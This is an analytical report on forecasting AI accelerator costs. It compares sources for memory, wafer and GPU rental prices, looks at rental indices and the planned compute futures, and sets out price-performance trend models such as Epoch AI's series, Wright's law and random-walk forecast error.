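Analyst models fill the gaps between published prices. SemiAnalysis' *Memory Model*, which it sells to clients, combines wafer capacity at each factory with yields, demand and contract prices, and covers HBM by generation and supplier. A model like this is useful for checking whether a price, a volume and a revenue figure are consistent. But its prices come from contracts, surveys or conversations with the industry, so it isn't independent evidence for the prices that went into it.

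Analysts' forecasts for conventional DRAM prices were too low at the start of the 2026 memory shortage. According to S&P Global (2026), analysts at the end of January expected the average price to rise over the year by 54% at Micron and 78% at SK Hynix. For HBM, they expected increases of 8% at Samsung, 1% at SK Hynix and 22% at Micron. TrendForce, cited by IntuitionLabs, found that contract prices for conventional DRAM rose by 93% to 98% in the first quarter alone. Averaging many analysts' forecasts would not have helped much, because they were all working from similar information.

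Their forecasts also differ widely during contract negotiations. In late August 2026, Money Today's *HBM and foundry prices also rise.. Samsung Electronics' semiconductor 'double boost'* (2026) reported an expected 44% rise in the average HBM price for 2027. Five weeks later, TrendForce forecast a 121% rise. Applied to TrendForce's 2026 average of $1.67 per gigabit, the two forecasts imply 2027 memory costs of about $5,500 and $8,500 for a 288 GB accelerator.

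In a teardown, an engineering firm opens a finished accelerator and measures its components, as TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* does for a Micron HBM3E stack. Teardowns show who supplied the dies and how large they are, which improves the quantities in a bill of materials, but they can't show what Nvidia paid. They also describe only the unit the engineers bought, and Nvidia may use another supplier's memory in the next one.

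Stanford's *Memory Prices* is a free data set of prices per gigabyte that includes HBM. It charts the lowest price found at each date, so it works for comparing prices across decades but tends to understate what a large buyer pays during a shortage.

### TSMC's 2027 price rise

Press reports of how much TSMC will raise wafer prices in 2027 range from 3% to 6% at the low end to about 25% at the high end. Between these, Nikkei Asia reported in July 2026 that TSMC would raise its base prices by 5% to 10%, depending on the customer and the product. Nikkei also reported that customers who order more wafers for high-performance computing than they originally forecast would pay a further 10% to 15%, according to MacRumors' *Apple Chipmaker TSMC Plans Price Hikes of Up to 10% in 2027* (2026).

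Adding the top of the two ranges gives 25%. If TSMC applies the premium to the price after the base rise, the increase is 26.5%. Either figure applies only to the extra wafers, and the average increase for a customer is

average rise = b + s × e × (1 + b)

where b is the base rise, e is the premium for extra wafers and s is the share of the order that exceeds the forecast.

| Share of wafers beyond the customer's forecast | Average rise at the low end (b = 5%, e = 10%) | Average rise at the high end (b = 10%, e = 15%) |
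|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 10% |
| 10% | 6% | 12% |
| 30% | 8% | 15% |

A customer's average cost next year depends on this average rise, but the cost of each accelerator beyond those planned depends on the price of the extra wafers. The 10% and 25% figures can therefore both be correct. The 3% to 6% reports overlap only the bottom of Nikkei's range, and may cover different customers or nodes.

At least four outlets carried the Nikkei story within a day or so. TechSpot's *TSMC plans up to 10% price increases on advanced and mature nodes* and MacRumors summarised it. CNA's *TSMC to raise chipmaking prices by up to 10% in 2027*, a Reuters story, and 聯合新聞網's *明年調漲晶片價格？* added TSMC's reply that it did not comment on prices and that its pricing was "strategic, not opportunistic". These reports all repeat the same leak, so together they are one piece of evidence about the size of the rise. Nikkei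 cited several people, which makes its story stronger than a leak from one person, but those people may have been on the same side of the negotiation.

TSMC's refusal to comment neither supports nor undermines the Nikkei report, since a company that never discusses prices would give the same answer to a false report. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in June that he would like to raise prices, but that TSMC would avoid the abrupt increases some memory makers had imposed. His remark supports the direction of the Nikkei report and makes a very large general increase less likely. Li (2026), in *TSMC raises 2027 chip prices, giving Intel fresh pricing room*, points out that the planned increases could give Intel and others more freedom to raise their own prices, so those companies might also want customers to expect TSMC's increases.

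Later evidence suggests that the increase is going ahead. In November, TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) reported that Taiwanese chip designers had begun receiving notices that prices would rise from the first quarter of 2027. A notice is better evidence than an account of negotiations because the seller has committed to a price. The 20% maximum is for foundry prices in general and may not apply to the nodes that accelerators use.

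TSMC's accounts for early 2027 will offer a check on the leaked price rise. Revenue per wafer can't be used, because the available wafer counts disagree by as much as the reported rise, but gross margin is more promising. It was 66% in the third quarter of 2026, and raising all of TSMC's prices by 5% to 10% would lift it to between 68% and 69% if costs stayed the same. However, Nikkei's sources described the increase as a response to more expensive materials, equipment and overseas factories, so costs will probably rise too, and an unchanged margin would be compatible with the leak.

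Uncertainty about wafer prices has little effect on the estimated cost of an accelerator. A 10% rise on a $17,000 wafer adds about $90 to the cost of the two logic dies in a B200, and a 26.5% rise adds about $240. Using the wrong HBM price can make the estimate wrong by thousands of dollars, so checking memory prices is a better use of time.

### Which source to use for which forecast

A forecast may need the level of a price, its direction or the timing of a turn, and few sources are good for all three. Spot prices can change daily and should show a turn before annual contracts do, but a thin market also produces false signals. Leaks can appear before a price takes effect. A leak that gives a dollar price for a named product is much more useful than one that gives a percentage rise over an unstated base. The grades in the table apply to forecasting production cost and assume that the forecaster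 has traced every report to its origin.

| Source | Level | Direction | Turning point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | Good for averages, if an independent volume exists | Good, but late | Poor |
| Surveyed contract prices | Good | Good | Fair for quarterly DDR5 contracts, poor for annual HBM contracts |
| Spot quotes | Poor for large buyers, fair for buyers without contracts | Fair | Fair |
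| Customs unit values | Poor | Fair | Poor |
| Official price indices | None | Good | Fair |
| Analyst models | Fair | Fair | Poor |
| Teardowns | None for prices, good for quantities | None | None |
| Press leaks | Fair if they give the product, date and unit | Fair | Fair |

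## Rental prices: posted rates, transactions, indices and futures

Most compute is rented under private contracts. The hourly rates that cloud companies publish on their websites are much easier to find than wafer or memory prices, but they can barely move while contract prices rise by more than a third. A rental figure is useful in a forecast only if the forecaster knows which part of the market it describes.

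### Rental terms and where the volume trades

Short-term rentals last less than three months. On-demand customers pay a posted hourly rate and can stop at any time. Interruptible capacity, which cloud companies confusingly call "spot", is usually cheaper because the provider can take it back at short notice. Most providers use short rentals to sell capacity their contracts leave unused, though Runpod, Lambda and a few others specialise in them, according to SemiAnalysis.

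Start-ups and smaller AI labs are the main buyers of contracts lasting between three months and three years. SemiAnalysis considers the one-year contract the most sensitive sign of a shortage, because it reflects demand from both ordinary customers and large labs that have outgrown their longer contracts.

The largest AI labs sign offtakes, agreements to take the output of a whole cluster for four or five years. These clusters draw 50 or 100 megawatts or more. The sellers are often neoclouds, smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave that specialise in AI. A neocloud can borrow against a signed offtake, and it borrows on better terms when a hyperscaler (a giant cloud company such as Microsoft or Google) signs the contract and passes the capacity on to the lab.

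SemiAnalysis finds that most of the market trades on contracts of at least six months, which buyers and sellers negotiate privately. Smaller buyers often go through brokers who advertise on WhatsApp and Telegram, according to Hindustan Times' *AI compute is the new oil*. Rates posted on websites therefore apply to only a small part of the market.

For large offtakes, the public sometimes learns the total value but not the hourly rate. A forecaster can then calculate

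implied rent = contract value ÷ (number of accelerators × hours)

A cluster of 50,000 accelerators that brings in $2.2 billion a year earns about $5 per accelerator-hour. If the provider delivers the cluster in stages, counting every accelerator from the first day makes the implied rent too low. The customer may also pay less than the contract's stated value. Anthropic has committed up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX for computing capacity through 2029, according to Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*, but the agreement can be cancelled on 90 days' notice after early 2027, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”*.

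### What rents did from 2023 to 2026

The H100 has the longest public price series of any single chip. The table gives selected periods from the price history that accompanies SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, in dollars per GPU-hour. The composite index combines rates from many providers. The ranges run from the 25th to the 75th percentile.

| Period | One-year contract | On-demand | Composite index |
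|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | 2.65–3.30 | – | 6.62 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 1.90–2.10 | 2.85–3.15 | 3.91 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 1.80–2.10 | 2.50–3.00 | 3.34 |
| October 2025 | 1.45–1.95 | 2.20–3.00 | 2.84 |
| January 2026 | 1.50–2.05 | 2.20–3.00 | 2.82 |
| February 2026 | 1.80–2.35 | Sold out | 2.83 |
| March 2026 | 2.00–2.70 | Sold out | 2.80 |
| April 2026 | 2.10–2.70 | Sold out | – |

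The midpoint of the one-year range fell from about $2.98 in the second half of 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025, or 24% a year. Extending that decline would have given a forecast of about $1.51 for March 2026, but the actual midpoint was $2.35, 55% higher.

Press accounts often make the earlier fall look larger than it was. A column in Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, describes a drop from $8 an hour in early 2024 to less than $2 in late 2025. The $8 was a peak rate for immediate rental at a time when one-year contracts cost $2.50 to $3.10, but the later figure matches the one-year contract price by then. Comparing one-year contracts at both dates gives a fall of about 39% instead of more than 75%.

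Rents kept rising after the spring, though more slowly for the H100. Silicon Data's daily index put the H100 at about $2.64 in late May and $2.77 in October. Over roughly the same period, its B200 index rose from about $5.30 to $5.86. In the week to 28 November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the H100 at $2.95, the H200 at $6.88, the B200 at $9.52 and the B300 at $10.85. EconoTimes calls these prices "implied" and does not explain how they were calculated, so they cannot be treated as a continuation of Silicon Data's series.

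That same week, SemiAnalysis reportedly told clients that SpaceX, which develops Grok and rents accelerators to rival AI companies, had cut its hourly rates for Blackwell accelerators from $15–15.50 to $10–12. The cut applied to small clusters on short terms, according to the Vietnamese news report *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (CafeF, 2026). SpaceX was also looking for a tenant for about 50,000 H200s because Anthropic reportedly would not renew its lease on them.

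New Street Research, an analysis firm, thinks SpaceX only brought small customers' rates closer to those that large customers already paid, and that this is not the start of a general fall. EconoTimes's figures support that reading. The weekly changes it reports imply prices of about $9.10 for a B200 and $11.50 for a B300 the week before, so SpaceX had been asking 30% to 70% more than the going rate.

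Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, gave a third account. According to IT之家, he wrote that rents were falling for clusters of fewer than about 5,000 accelerators but rising, sometimes substantially, for large clusters suited to training, and that SpaceX's average rent was going up. Musk has an obvious interest in saying so, but if he is right, indices that rely on small rentals would show falling prices while rents rose for the large clusters that make up most of the market's value.

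### Why rents rose while chips improved

Better chips lower the cost of an hour of compute only if someone can buy, install and power them. Before late 2025, most observers expected H100 rents to drop quickly as cheaper compute on Blackwell accelerators became available. Rents rose instead, which SemiAnalysis attributes to demand from open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run), from image and video generation, and above all from AI agents. By March 2026, it could hardly find H100s, H200s or B200s to rent for any length of time, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September.

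Supply was fixed for several months, so rents rose until some customers gave up on renting. SemiAnalysis argues that customers would tolerate much higher rents, because AI tools are worth perhaps five to ten times what they cost to use. That estimate relies heavily on the firm's own experience with coding agents, so it is weak evidence about the average customer. But rents in late 2026 were well above the roughly $3 an hour that a Blackwell accelerator cost its owner, which suggests that scarcity accounted for much of the price.

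Existing customers made the shortage worse by keeping their accelerators. On-demand users would not release theirs because they might not get them back. When Blackwell arrived, AI labs renewed their H100 and H200 clusters, in some cases at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier. H100s also remained good value for some training work, so Blackwell added to the older chips instead of replacing them.

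Higher component prices also raised rents by discouraging cloud companies from adding capacity, an effect that an owner's cost calculation misses. When memory prices jumped in January 2026, server makers raised their prices by more than their own costs had risen. Some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned new clusters because the expected returns were too low, which pushed up rents on accelerators bought years earlier. SemiAnalysis describes this effect but doesn't measure it, and demand was accelerating in the same weeks, so a forecaster can't tell how much of the rise came from memory prices.

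Supply was less tight in parts of Asia, where CafeF reports surplus capacity. CafeF links the surplus to new US restrictions on shipping advanced chips and servers to some countries.

### Why posted rates move late and in steps

Providers of on-demand capacity lower their price if too many accelerators sit idle and may raise it if customers use them all. They make these changes only occasionally, so posted rates stay flat for long periods and then jump. Between jumps, changes in demand affect utilisation but not price. SemiAnalysis therefore recommends utilisation over price as the indicator of on-demand demand. It also finds that posted rates often change only after contract prices have moved.

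Prices for one-year H100 contracts rose 38% between October 2025 and March 2026, while the composite index fell by about 1%. The composite gives extra weight to hyperscalers, whose rates seldom change. The H100 version also includes survey data on contracts, but their weight is too small for the index to reflect the rise.

A different problem arises when a provider sells out, because new customers can no longer rent at its listed rate. Suppose three providers charge $2.00, $2.50 and $3.50, and the two cheaper ones sell out. A new customer now has to pay $3.50. An average of all three listed rates stays at $2.67 and so doesn't reflect the shortage. An average of available offers rises to $3.50, which looks like a price increase even though no provider has changed its rate.

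SemiAnalysis designed its composite so that a provider entering or leaving the panel should not by itself move the level. When a provider's data go missing, the index reuses that provider's last price for a limited time. The index also excludes implausibly large changes, which keeps out errors but may delay a genuine rise, because posted rates naturally change in jumps.

### How the indices differ

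No single figure can describe a market with such different terms, and the index makers have chosen different parts of it.

| Index | Price it measures | Where the data come from |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, one-year H100 | One-year contracts | Monthly survey of more than 100 buyers, sellers and cloud companies |
| SemiAnalysis, composite | Mainly current rental rates | Hourly prices from clouds, marketplaces and resellers, plus the H100 contract survey |
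| Silicon Data | On-demand rentals | Daily prices from about 100 sources |
| Ornn | Completed rentals | Transactions |
| Platts | On-demand and interruptible rentals in the US | Publicly available cloud services |
| Compute Desk | Bulk reserved capacity | Private transactions |

SemiAnalysis checks its survey against actual transactions, some of which it arranged itself. The survey's price range is the best public evidence of what contract customers pay, though a monthly survey can miss short-lived changes and reports a spread instead of one price. The quoted terms assume that the customer pays 25% in advance. At an interest rate of 10%, this advance adds 1% or 2% to the effective cost of a one-year contract, but about 6% to that of a five-year contract if the provider credits it evenly over the contract.

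Silicon Data tracks neoclouds and hyperscalers separately. *Silicon Data GPU Rental Index*, a third-party guide, gives a price for an H100 of about $2.60 an hour at neoclouds and on marketplaces, and about $7.40 at hyperscalers. The guide treats the hyperscalers' rates as ceilings that rarely move. One Silicon Data price for an H100 could therefore be almost three times as high as another, depending on the type of provider.

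Platts, the commodity price service of S&P Global, entered the market on 1 December 2026 with 16 daily assessments of rental prices for the H100, H200, B200 and B300. They cover on-demand and interruptible service, and give each price per GPU-hour and per million output tokens (the pieces of text a model generates). The assessments reflect conditions at 1:30 p.m. Central Time and include only publicly available services in the United States. Platts has long experience of assessing opaque commodity markets, but these assessments exclude most private contracts.

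Some index makers have commercial ties to the market they measure. Ornn also connects buyers with sellers of short-term capacity, according to Newcomer's *Compute Crunch*. Silicon Data does not broker capacity, but its investors include the trading firms DRW and Jump Trading, which plan to trade contracts that settle on its indices. These ties don't show that any index is biased, but they are a reason to prefer figures that several index makers report independently.

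### Where the indices disagree

In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis's composite price for the B200 was $3.68 an hour, a typical rate across providers. That same season, SemiAnalysis saw customers competing for interruptible B200s from Amazon, with some paying $14 an hour, almost four times as much, when little else was available.

In late May, the two indices diverged more sharply on the H100. Steve Hou, head of research at Silicon Data, published a chart in which Ornn's index jumped to about $3.20 and then fell to $2.63, while Silicon Data's rose gradually to $2.64. According to the guide to Silicon Data's index, Ornn's probably covers a narrower part of the market and lets outliers through. That is possible, but a transaction index should also react faster to a real surge in demand than an index of advertised rates, which providers may not have updated.

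The size of the spike is uncertain. LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows* reports a peak of $2.94 on 25 May, followed by a fall of 3% to 9%. It is unclear from either account whether many customers paid the higher price. The two indices were within a cent of each other afterwards, so the choice between them would have made little difference to a forecaster using monthly or quarterly averages.

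In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared an index of completed neocloud rentals, at $2.74 an hour, with the median advertised on-demand rate, which was 29% higher at $3.53. The index gives more weight to larger rentals, while the median counts each of 36 listings from 34 providers equally, regardless of the provider's size. If customers mostly choose cheaper providers, the average completed rental will cost less than the median listing, even when everyone pays the listed price.

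EconoTimes warns against comparing the two figures directly, since they also cover different periods. But Silicon Data's October figure of $2.77 is close to the transaction index, so about $2.75 is a reasonable estimate of the H100's short-term rent at neoclouds that month. The advertised median is a better guide to what a small customer without a contract might have to pay.

The sources disagree most about Blackwell accelerators. A B200 has 2.28 times the Total Processing Performance (TPP) of an H100. Renting a unit of TPP cost 7% less on a B200 than on an H100 at Silicon Data's October prices, but 42% more at EconoTimes's late November prices. The October prices suggest that renters get cheaper compute from newer chips, while the November prices suggest that owners raise rents by more than the gain in performance.

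The H200, which matches the H100 in TPP but has more and faster memory, rented for 2.3 times as much in the EconoTimes figures. Memory is the likely reason, but a gap that wide probably also reflects a shortage of H200s.

### Compute futures and their regulators

A futures contract fixes a price now for settlement later. When a cash-settled compute future expires, one side pays the other the difference between the agreed price and a rental index, and nobody delivers any accelerators. An AI developer could buy futures before a planned training run, so that if rents rose, the payout would offset the higher bill. A cloud company could sell futures to protect itself against a fall in rents.

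CME Group (2026), which runs several large US derivatives exchanges, planned to launch H100 and B200 futures on 5 October. The contracts would settle on Silicon Data's indices, and each would represent a month's rent of one accelerator, or about $2,000 for an H100 at October prices. Traders could take positions up to 36 months ahead.

The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) had doubts about the underlying market. Its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) notes that buyers and sellers mostly set prices in private deals, that a few dominant companies may have considerable pricing power, and that rents vary widely by provider, region and contract. An exchange may list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation. If a few trades can move the index, a trader might lose money on those trades and make far more on the futures.

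In September the CFTC extended its review to 9 November because the contracts raised "novel or complex" issues, according to *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (金融界, 2026). *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年* (金融界, 2026) reports that CME agreed in early November to 60 more days, which puts the earliest launch in 2027. In return, CME asked that no other regulated exchange be allowed to list similar contracts during the extension. CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, had already complained that the prediction market Kalshi offered a similar product while CME faced a long review, according to *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026).

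Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), CME's rival, announced futures on Ornn's index in May and was also still waiting for approval in November. If both launch, the two H100 contracts will settle on indices that have differed, on the late May chart, by as much as about 56 cents an hour, or roughly $400 on a month's rent.

Compute futures came sooner in Europe. On 3 December 2026, Compute Desk (2026) announced dollar futures on the H100, H200, B200 and B300, listed on a trading venue supervised by Cyprus's securities regulator and open only to professional participants. They settle on Compute Desk's indices of bulk reserved capacity. Its chief executive, Andrawes Bahou, had told the CFTC that indices of on-demand and short-term rentals were likely to attract manipulation, because those markets are small and cheap to influence. His company sells a competing index, but the CFTC raised much the same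 concern. However, outsiders can't check the private transactions behind Compute Desk's indices against published rates.

Companies tried to create a similar market for internet bandwidth in 1999, but they struggled to agree on a standard unit because reliability and quality varied so much, and the effort collapsed along with Enron, the energy company behind it. Compute is easier to standardize because a few chips are widely used, but those chips age quickly, and a cluster's value also depends on its location and networking.

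### What a futures price can tell a forecaster

The price of a future that settles at a later date is approximately

futures price = expected index value at settlement + risk premium

The risk premium is positive when buyers are more anxious to fix their costs than sellers are to fix their income, and negative in the opposite case. If many indebted neoclouds try to guarantee their revenue, futures prices could therefore be lower than the rents traders expect.

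For oil and metals, storage also links the futures price to today's price. If the futures price is far enough above today's, traders buy the commodity, store it and sell it later, which narrows the gap. Nobody can store an unused GPU-hour, so the price of a compute future can stay far above or below the current rent. That price therefore reflects expectations more directly, but mispricing is less likely to be corrected if few people trade.

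A liquid market would give forecasters an estimate of how quickly an old accelerator loses value, which owners currently have to assume when they choose a useful life. If the current rent is S and the price for settlement in T years is F, the expected yearly fall is

g = 1 − (F ÷ S)^(1/T)

Suppose the H100 index stands at $2.77 and a future that settles in three years trades at $1.50. These prices imply that rents will fall 18.5% a year. If sellers accepted a price 10% below the expected rent in exchange for certainty, the expected rent would be $1.67, and rents would fall 15.5% a year. The risk premium changes the estimate by less than investors' disagreement about useful lives does.

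The closest thing to a public forward price in November 2026 was SpaceX's offer of H200s for early 2027 at around $5 an hour, which no tenant had yet accepted. Sen compares it with a transaction price of $6.53 on Ornn's index. The 23% difference could mean that SpaceX expects rents to fall, or it could be a discount for renting a very large cluster. A futures price would remove much of this ambiguity, because the contract has a standard size and a buyer has agreed to the price.

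A futures price would still be a forecast of an index, and a customer's own rent may move differently, which traders call basis risk. If a developer had bought futures on SemiAnalysis's H100 composite in October 2025 to protect against higher contract rents, the hedge would have lost money by March 2026, because the composite fell by 4 cents an hour while one-year contracts rose by 65 cents. Futures on reserved capacity should track a large developer's costs better, and futures on on-demand rates should suit a small customer who rents by the hour.

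The contract also covers only one chip model. An H100 future for early 2030 would give the expected rent of an accelerator that will be more than seven years old, when most new compute will come from later designs. Converting that rent into a price for compute in general requires forecasting how much more the newer chips can do and how much extra customers will pay for their memory and speed. The late 2026 figures were not enough to determine whether a B200 was cheaper or more expensive than an H100 per unit of TPP.

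A futures price also reflects both the cost of supplying compute and the value of using it. A high price for 2028 could mean traders expect expensive memory, slow data centre construction or very strong demand for AI agents. Each would affect accelerator prices differently, and the futures price alone isn't enough to tell which of them traders expect.

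## Extrapolating price-performance trends

A forecaster who doesn't know future wafer, memory or rental prices can instead extend the trend in what a dollar has bought. This top-down method assumes that price-performance grows by a steady percentage each year:

performance per dollar after t years = performance per dollar at the start × (1 + g)^t

The forecaster estimates the growth rate g by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of past values, then extends the line into the future. The method needs very little data, but g combines the effects of chip design, yield, memory prices and the designer's margin, so the forecaster can't tell from g which of them is about to change.

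### Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 to 2025

The most complete series comes from Epoch AI, which covers 24 accelerators from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon, a Chinese designer. For each quarter, Epoch calculates

performance per dollar = sum of (TPP × units sold) ÷ sum of (purchase price × units sold)

Each chip counts in proportion to the money buyers spent on it. In constant 2025 dollars, one dollar bought about 0.56 units of Total Processing Performance (TPP) in the first quarter of 2023 and 1.4 in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch's fit to the 12 quarters gives growth of 49% a year (90% interval: 36% to 66%), or a doubling every 1.7 years. Without adjusting for inflation, the rate is 45%.

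Price-performance rose at only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The average dollar spent in 2025 bought 91% more performance than in 2024. Epoch assigns most chips a single price for their whole life, so almost all of the growth in its data comes from buyers switching to newer chips.

By the end of 2025, that switch was nearly complete. The GB200 and GB300 accounted for 79% of fourth-quarter spending, and the average dollar bought about as much TPP as a dollar spent on a GB300. Epoch's quarterly figures imply that TPP per dollar grew only 2.5% between the last two quarters. Moving all the remaining GB200 spending to GB300s would have added 6%. For TPP per dollar to grow 49% over another year, the average dollar would have to buy about 50% more TPP than a dollar spent on a GB300. If Nvidia charged $63,000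 for a successor, 50% more than for the GB300, the new chip would need 2.2 times the GB300's TPP.

The 49% figure also depends on how it is calculated. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives 40% a year, because early 2023 was well above the fitted line. Refitting the line with the GB300 counted at its 8-bit speed, which leaves out its extra 4-bit performance, also gives 40%.

A longer comparison supports the higher rate. Epoch finds that the GB300 gives 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100, which Nvidia launched in 2016. That is growth of about 49% a year over nine years. However, the comparison uses only two chips, and the GB300 was among Nvidia's best chips for performance per dollar.

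Epoch's earlier estimates were lower. Rahman (2024) estimated that performance per dollar improves around 30% each year, and a separate Epoch estimate put the rate at 37%. The difference is not good evidence of an acceleration, because Epoch changed how it measured price-performance. For the older series, Epoch divided the release price of a complete Nvidia server by its eight accelerators and adjusted for inflation with a producer price index for the data industry. The 2026 series uses the price of the accelerator alone, adjusts with consumer prices, and weights each chip by spending.

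The older method measures what the leading chip offered at launch, while the newer one measures what buyers got. A release-date series should therefore change trend earlier, since customers take a year or more to move most of their spending to a new generation. The 37% estimate is also just inside the interval around 49%.

### From growth to cost

If performance per dollar grows at a rate g, the cost of a fixed amount of computing power falls by

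yearly fall in unit cost = g ÷ (1 + g)

Annual price-performance growth of 49% therefore cuts unit cost by 33% a year. The table shows this conversion for several estimates of the historical trend, all based on purchase prices in constant dollars.

| Growth assumption | Growth per year | Yearly fall in unit cost | Gain over five years | Cost after five years of compute that costs $100 now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
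| 2023 to mid-2024 only | 6% | 6% | 1.3 times | $75 |
| Epoch's interval, low end | 36% | 26% | 4.7 times | $21 |
| Epoch's earlier estimate | 37% | 27% | 4.8 times | $21 |
| First quarter to last quarter | 40% | 29% | 5.4 times | $18 |
| Epoch's central estimate | 49% | 33% | 7.3 times | $14 |
| Epoch's interval, high end | 66% | 40% | 12.6 times | $8 |

A company planning a budget in ordinary dollars should use the 45% nominal annual rate, which implies a 6.4-fold improvement in price-performance over five years. A budget based on 49% would fall about 13% short if the 45% trend held exactly.

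### What the series leaves out

The series stops at the end of 2025 because Epoch AI's sales estimates for later quarters are incomplete, so the 49% growth rate since 2023 does not reflect the 2026 increases in memory and rental prices. Epoch's *Trends in AI* dashboard still gave that rate when it was updated on 5 November 2026.

Epoch uses fixed chip prices, so its estimates miss most price changes after a chip's launch. If Nvidia charged 15% more for the GB200 and GB300, and customers bought the same mix of accelerators as in the last quarter of 2025, actual performance per dollar would fall by about 11%. Epoch's estimate would not change unless Epoch updated its prices.

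The trend is sensitive to spending on in-house chips, which Epoch prices near procurement cost. If 10% of spending moved from GB300s to TPU v6es, average price-performance would rise by 15% without any chip becoming better or cheaper.

The series also uses peak speeds and counts chips when designers sell them, which can be months before the chips do useful work. It leaves out accelerators that Epoch's sales data do not track, such as Microsoft's Maia, Meta's MTIA and the chips made by Cerebras and Groq.

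### Wright's law

A time trend assumes that costs fall as the years pass, whatever the industry does. Wright's law, named after Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aeroplane manufacturing, links cost to cumulative output, the total number of units ever made. The two rules are

time trend: cost = cost today × e^(−kt)

Wright's law: cost = cost today × (Z ÷ Z₀)^(−w)

Here k is the yearly rate of decline, Z₀ is cumulative output today, and Z is cumulative output at the date of the forecast. Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so a larger w means that producers gain more from experience. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimated w at 0.85 for transistors, 0.68 for DRAM and 0.38 for solar panels, so each doubling cut costs by about 44%, 38% and 23% respectively.

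If cumulative output grows at a constant logarithmic rate r, the two rules give the same forecast and

w = k ÷ r

The economist Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that if unit cost falls exponentially at rate k while cumulative output grows exponentially at rate r, cost follows Wright's law with exponent w = k/r. For AI accelerators, price-performance growth of 49% a year gives k = 0.40. Epoch estimates that the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024, so r is about 0.92 if cumulative output grows at the same pace. That makes w about 0.44, and each doubling of the compute ever sold would cut the cost per unit of compute by 26%.

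The time trend and Wright's law give different forecasts once output growth changes. If cumulative output grew only 1.5 times a year, Wright's law with an exponent of 0.44 would imply price-performance growth of 19% a year, or a 2.4-fold gain over five years, while the time trend would still give a 7.3-fold gain. Under Wright's law, a memory shortage that limited how many accelerators designers could build would also slow the fall in their cost.

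The recent record does not fit Wright's law well. Quarterly sales of computing power grew roughly sixfold in 2023, faster than in later years, but price-performance barely improved until mid-2024. A delay could explain part of this, because designers settle a chip's main features long before it sells in volume. But *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright's original argument covered better manufacturing of a fixed design, not new designs. Improving the yield of an existing logic die is much closer to his case than moving from the H100 to the GB300.

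It is also hard to decide which output to count. TSMC gains experience with N5 wafers by making phone chips as well as accelerators, and memory makers gain it from all the DRAM they produce. Even when experience lowers Nvidia's production cost, purchase prices may not fall, because Nvidia can keep the saving as margin.

### Testing both rules on other technologies

Accelerator data cover too few years to show which rule forecasts better, so the best evidence comes from other products. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy et al., 2013) tested six rules on 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. It used hindcasting, which means fitting a rule to the data up to some past year and comparing its forecasts for later years with what happened.

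Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and the time trend was almost as accurate. A rule based on yearly output instead of cumulative output did worse over short horizons. Nagy and colleagues dropped one rule that combined time and cumulative output because it forecast badly, despite fitting past data well. The differences between technologies were about ten times as large as the differences between rules, so a forecaster gains more from knowing how erratic a technology's costs are than from choosing the best formula.

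Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison for 51 technologies and explained why the results are so close. Cumulative output smooths out the ups and downs in production, so it usually follows a nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which makes the two rules almost impossible to tell apart. Wright's law was only slightly better, even though the test used actual future output, which no real forecaster knows.

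For an ordinary forecast to a given date, the time trend is therefore more practical. Wright's law is useful for estimating what would happen if output grew faster or slower, but only if higher output causes costs to fall. Falling costs can also increase output, since cheaper products sell in larger numbers.

### How forecast error grows

A fitted line makes it look as though costs will return to the trend after a bad year. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, argue that shocks last. They model the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

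y in year t = y in year t − 1 + μ + random shock

The drift μ is the average yearly change, which is negative when costs fall. A forecast starts from the latest value instead of the fitted line and adds μ for each future year. If K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks and m is the number of past changes used to estimate μ, the error in a forecast τ years ahead has a variance of

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

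The first term of the forecast variance comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from error in the estimated drift. The forecaster repeats that error every year, so this term grows with the square of the horizon, and it is large when the history is short. With five past annual changes, the two terms are equal at five years, and at ten years the drift error contributes twice as much variance as the shocks.

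For Wright's law, Lafond and colleagues derive a similar formula:

K² × (τ + (sum of future output growth)² ÷ (sum of squared past output growth))

K now measures shocks around Wright's law, and both sums use yearly changes in the logarithm of cumulative output. If output grows at a constant rate, the formula reduces to the one for the time trend. If output grows faster in the future than it did in the past, the forecast is less certain, because the forecaster is applying the exponent w far beyond the range of the data.

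Farmer and Lafond tested their formula on 53 technologies with improving costs. From six years of data at a time, they made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years. Errors grew with the horizon as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. They found that a rise or fall tends to continue into the next year, and they added a parameter, θ, for this. A value of 0.63 matched the observed errors. Over long horizons it roughly multiplies the variance by

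(1 + θ)² ÷ (1 + θ²) = 1.9

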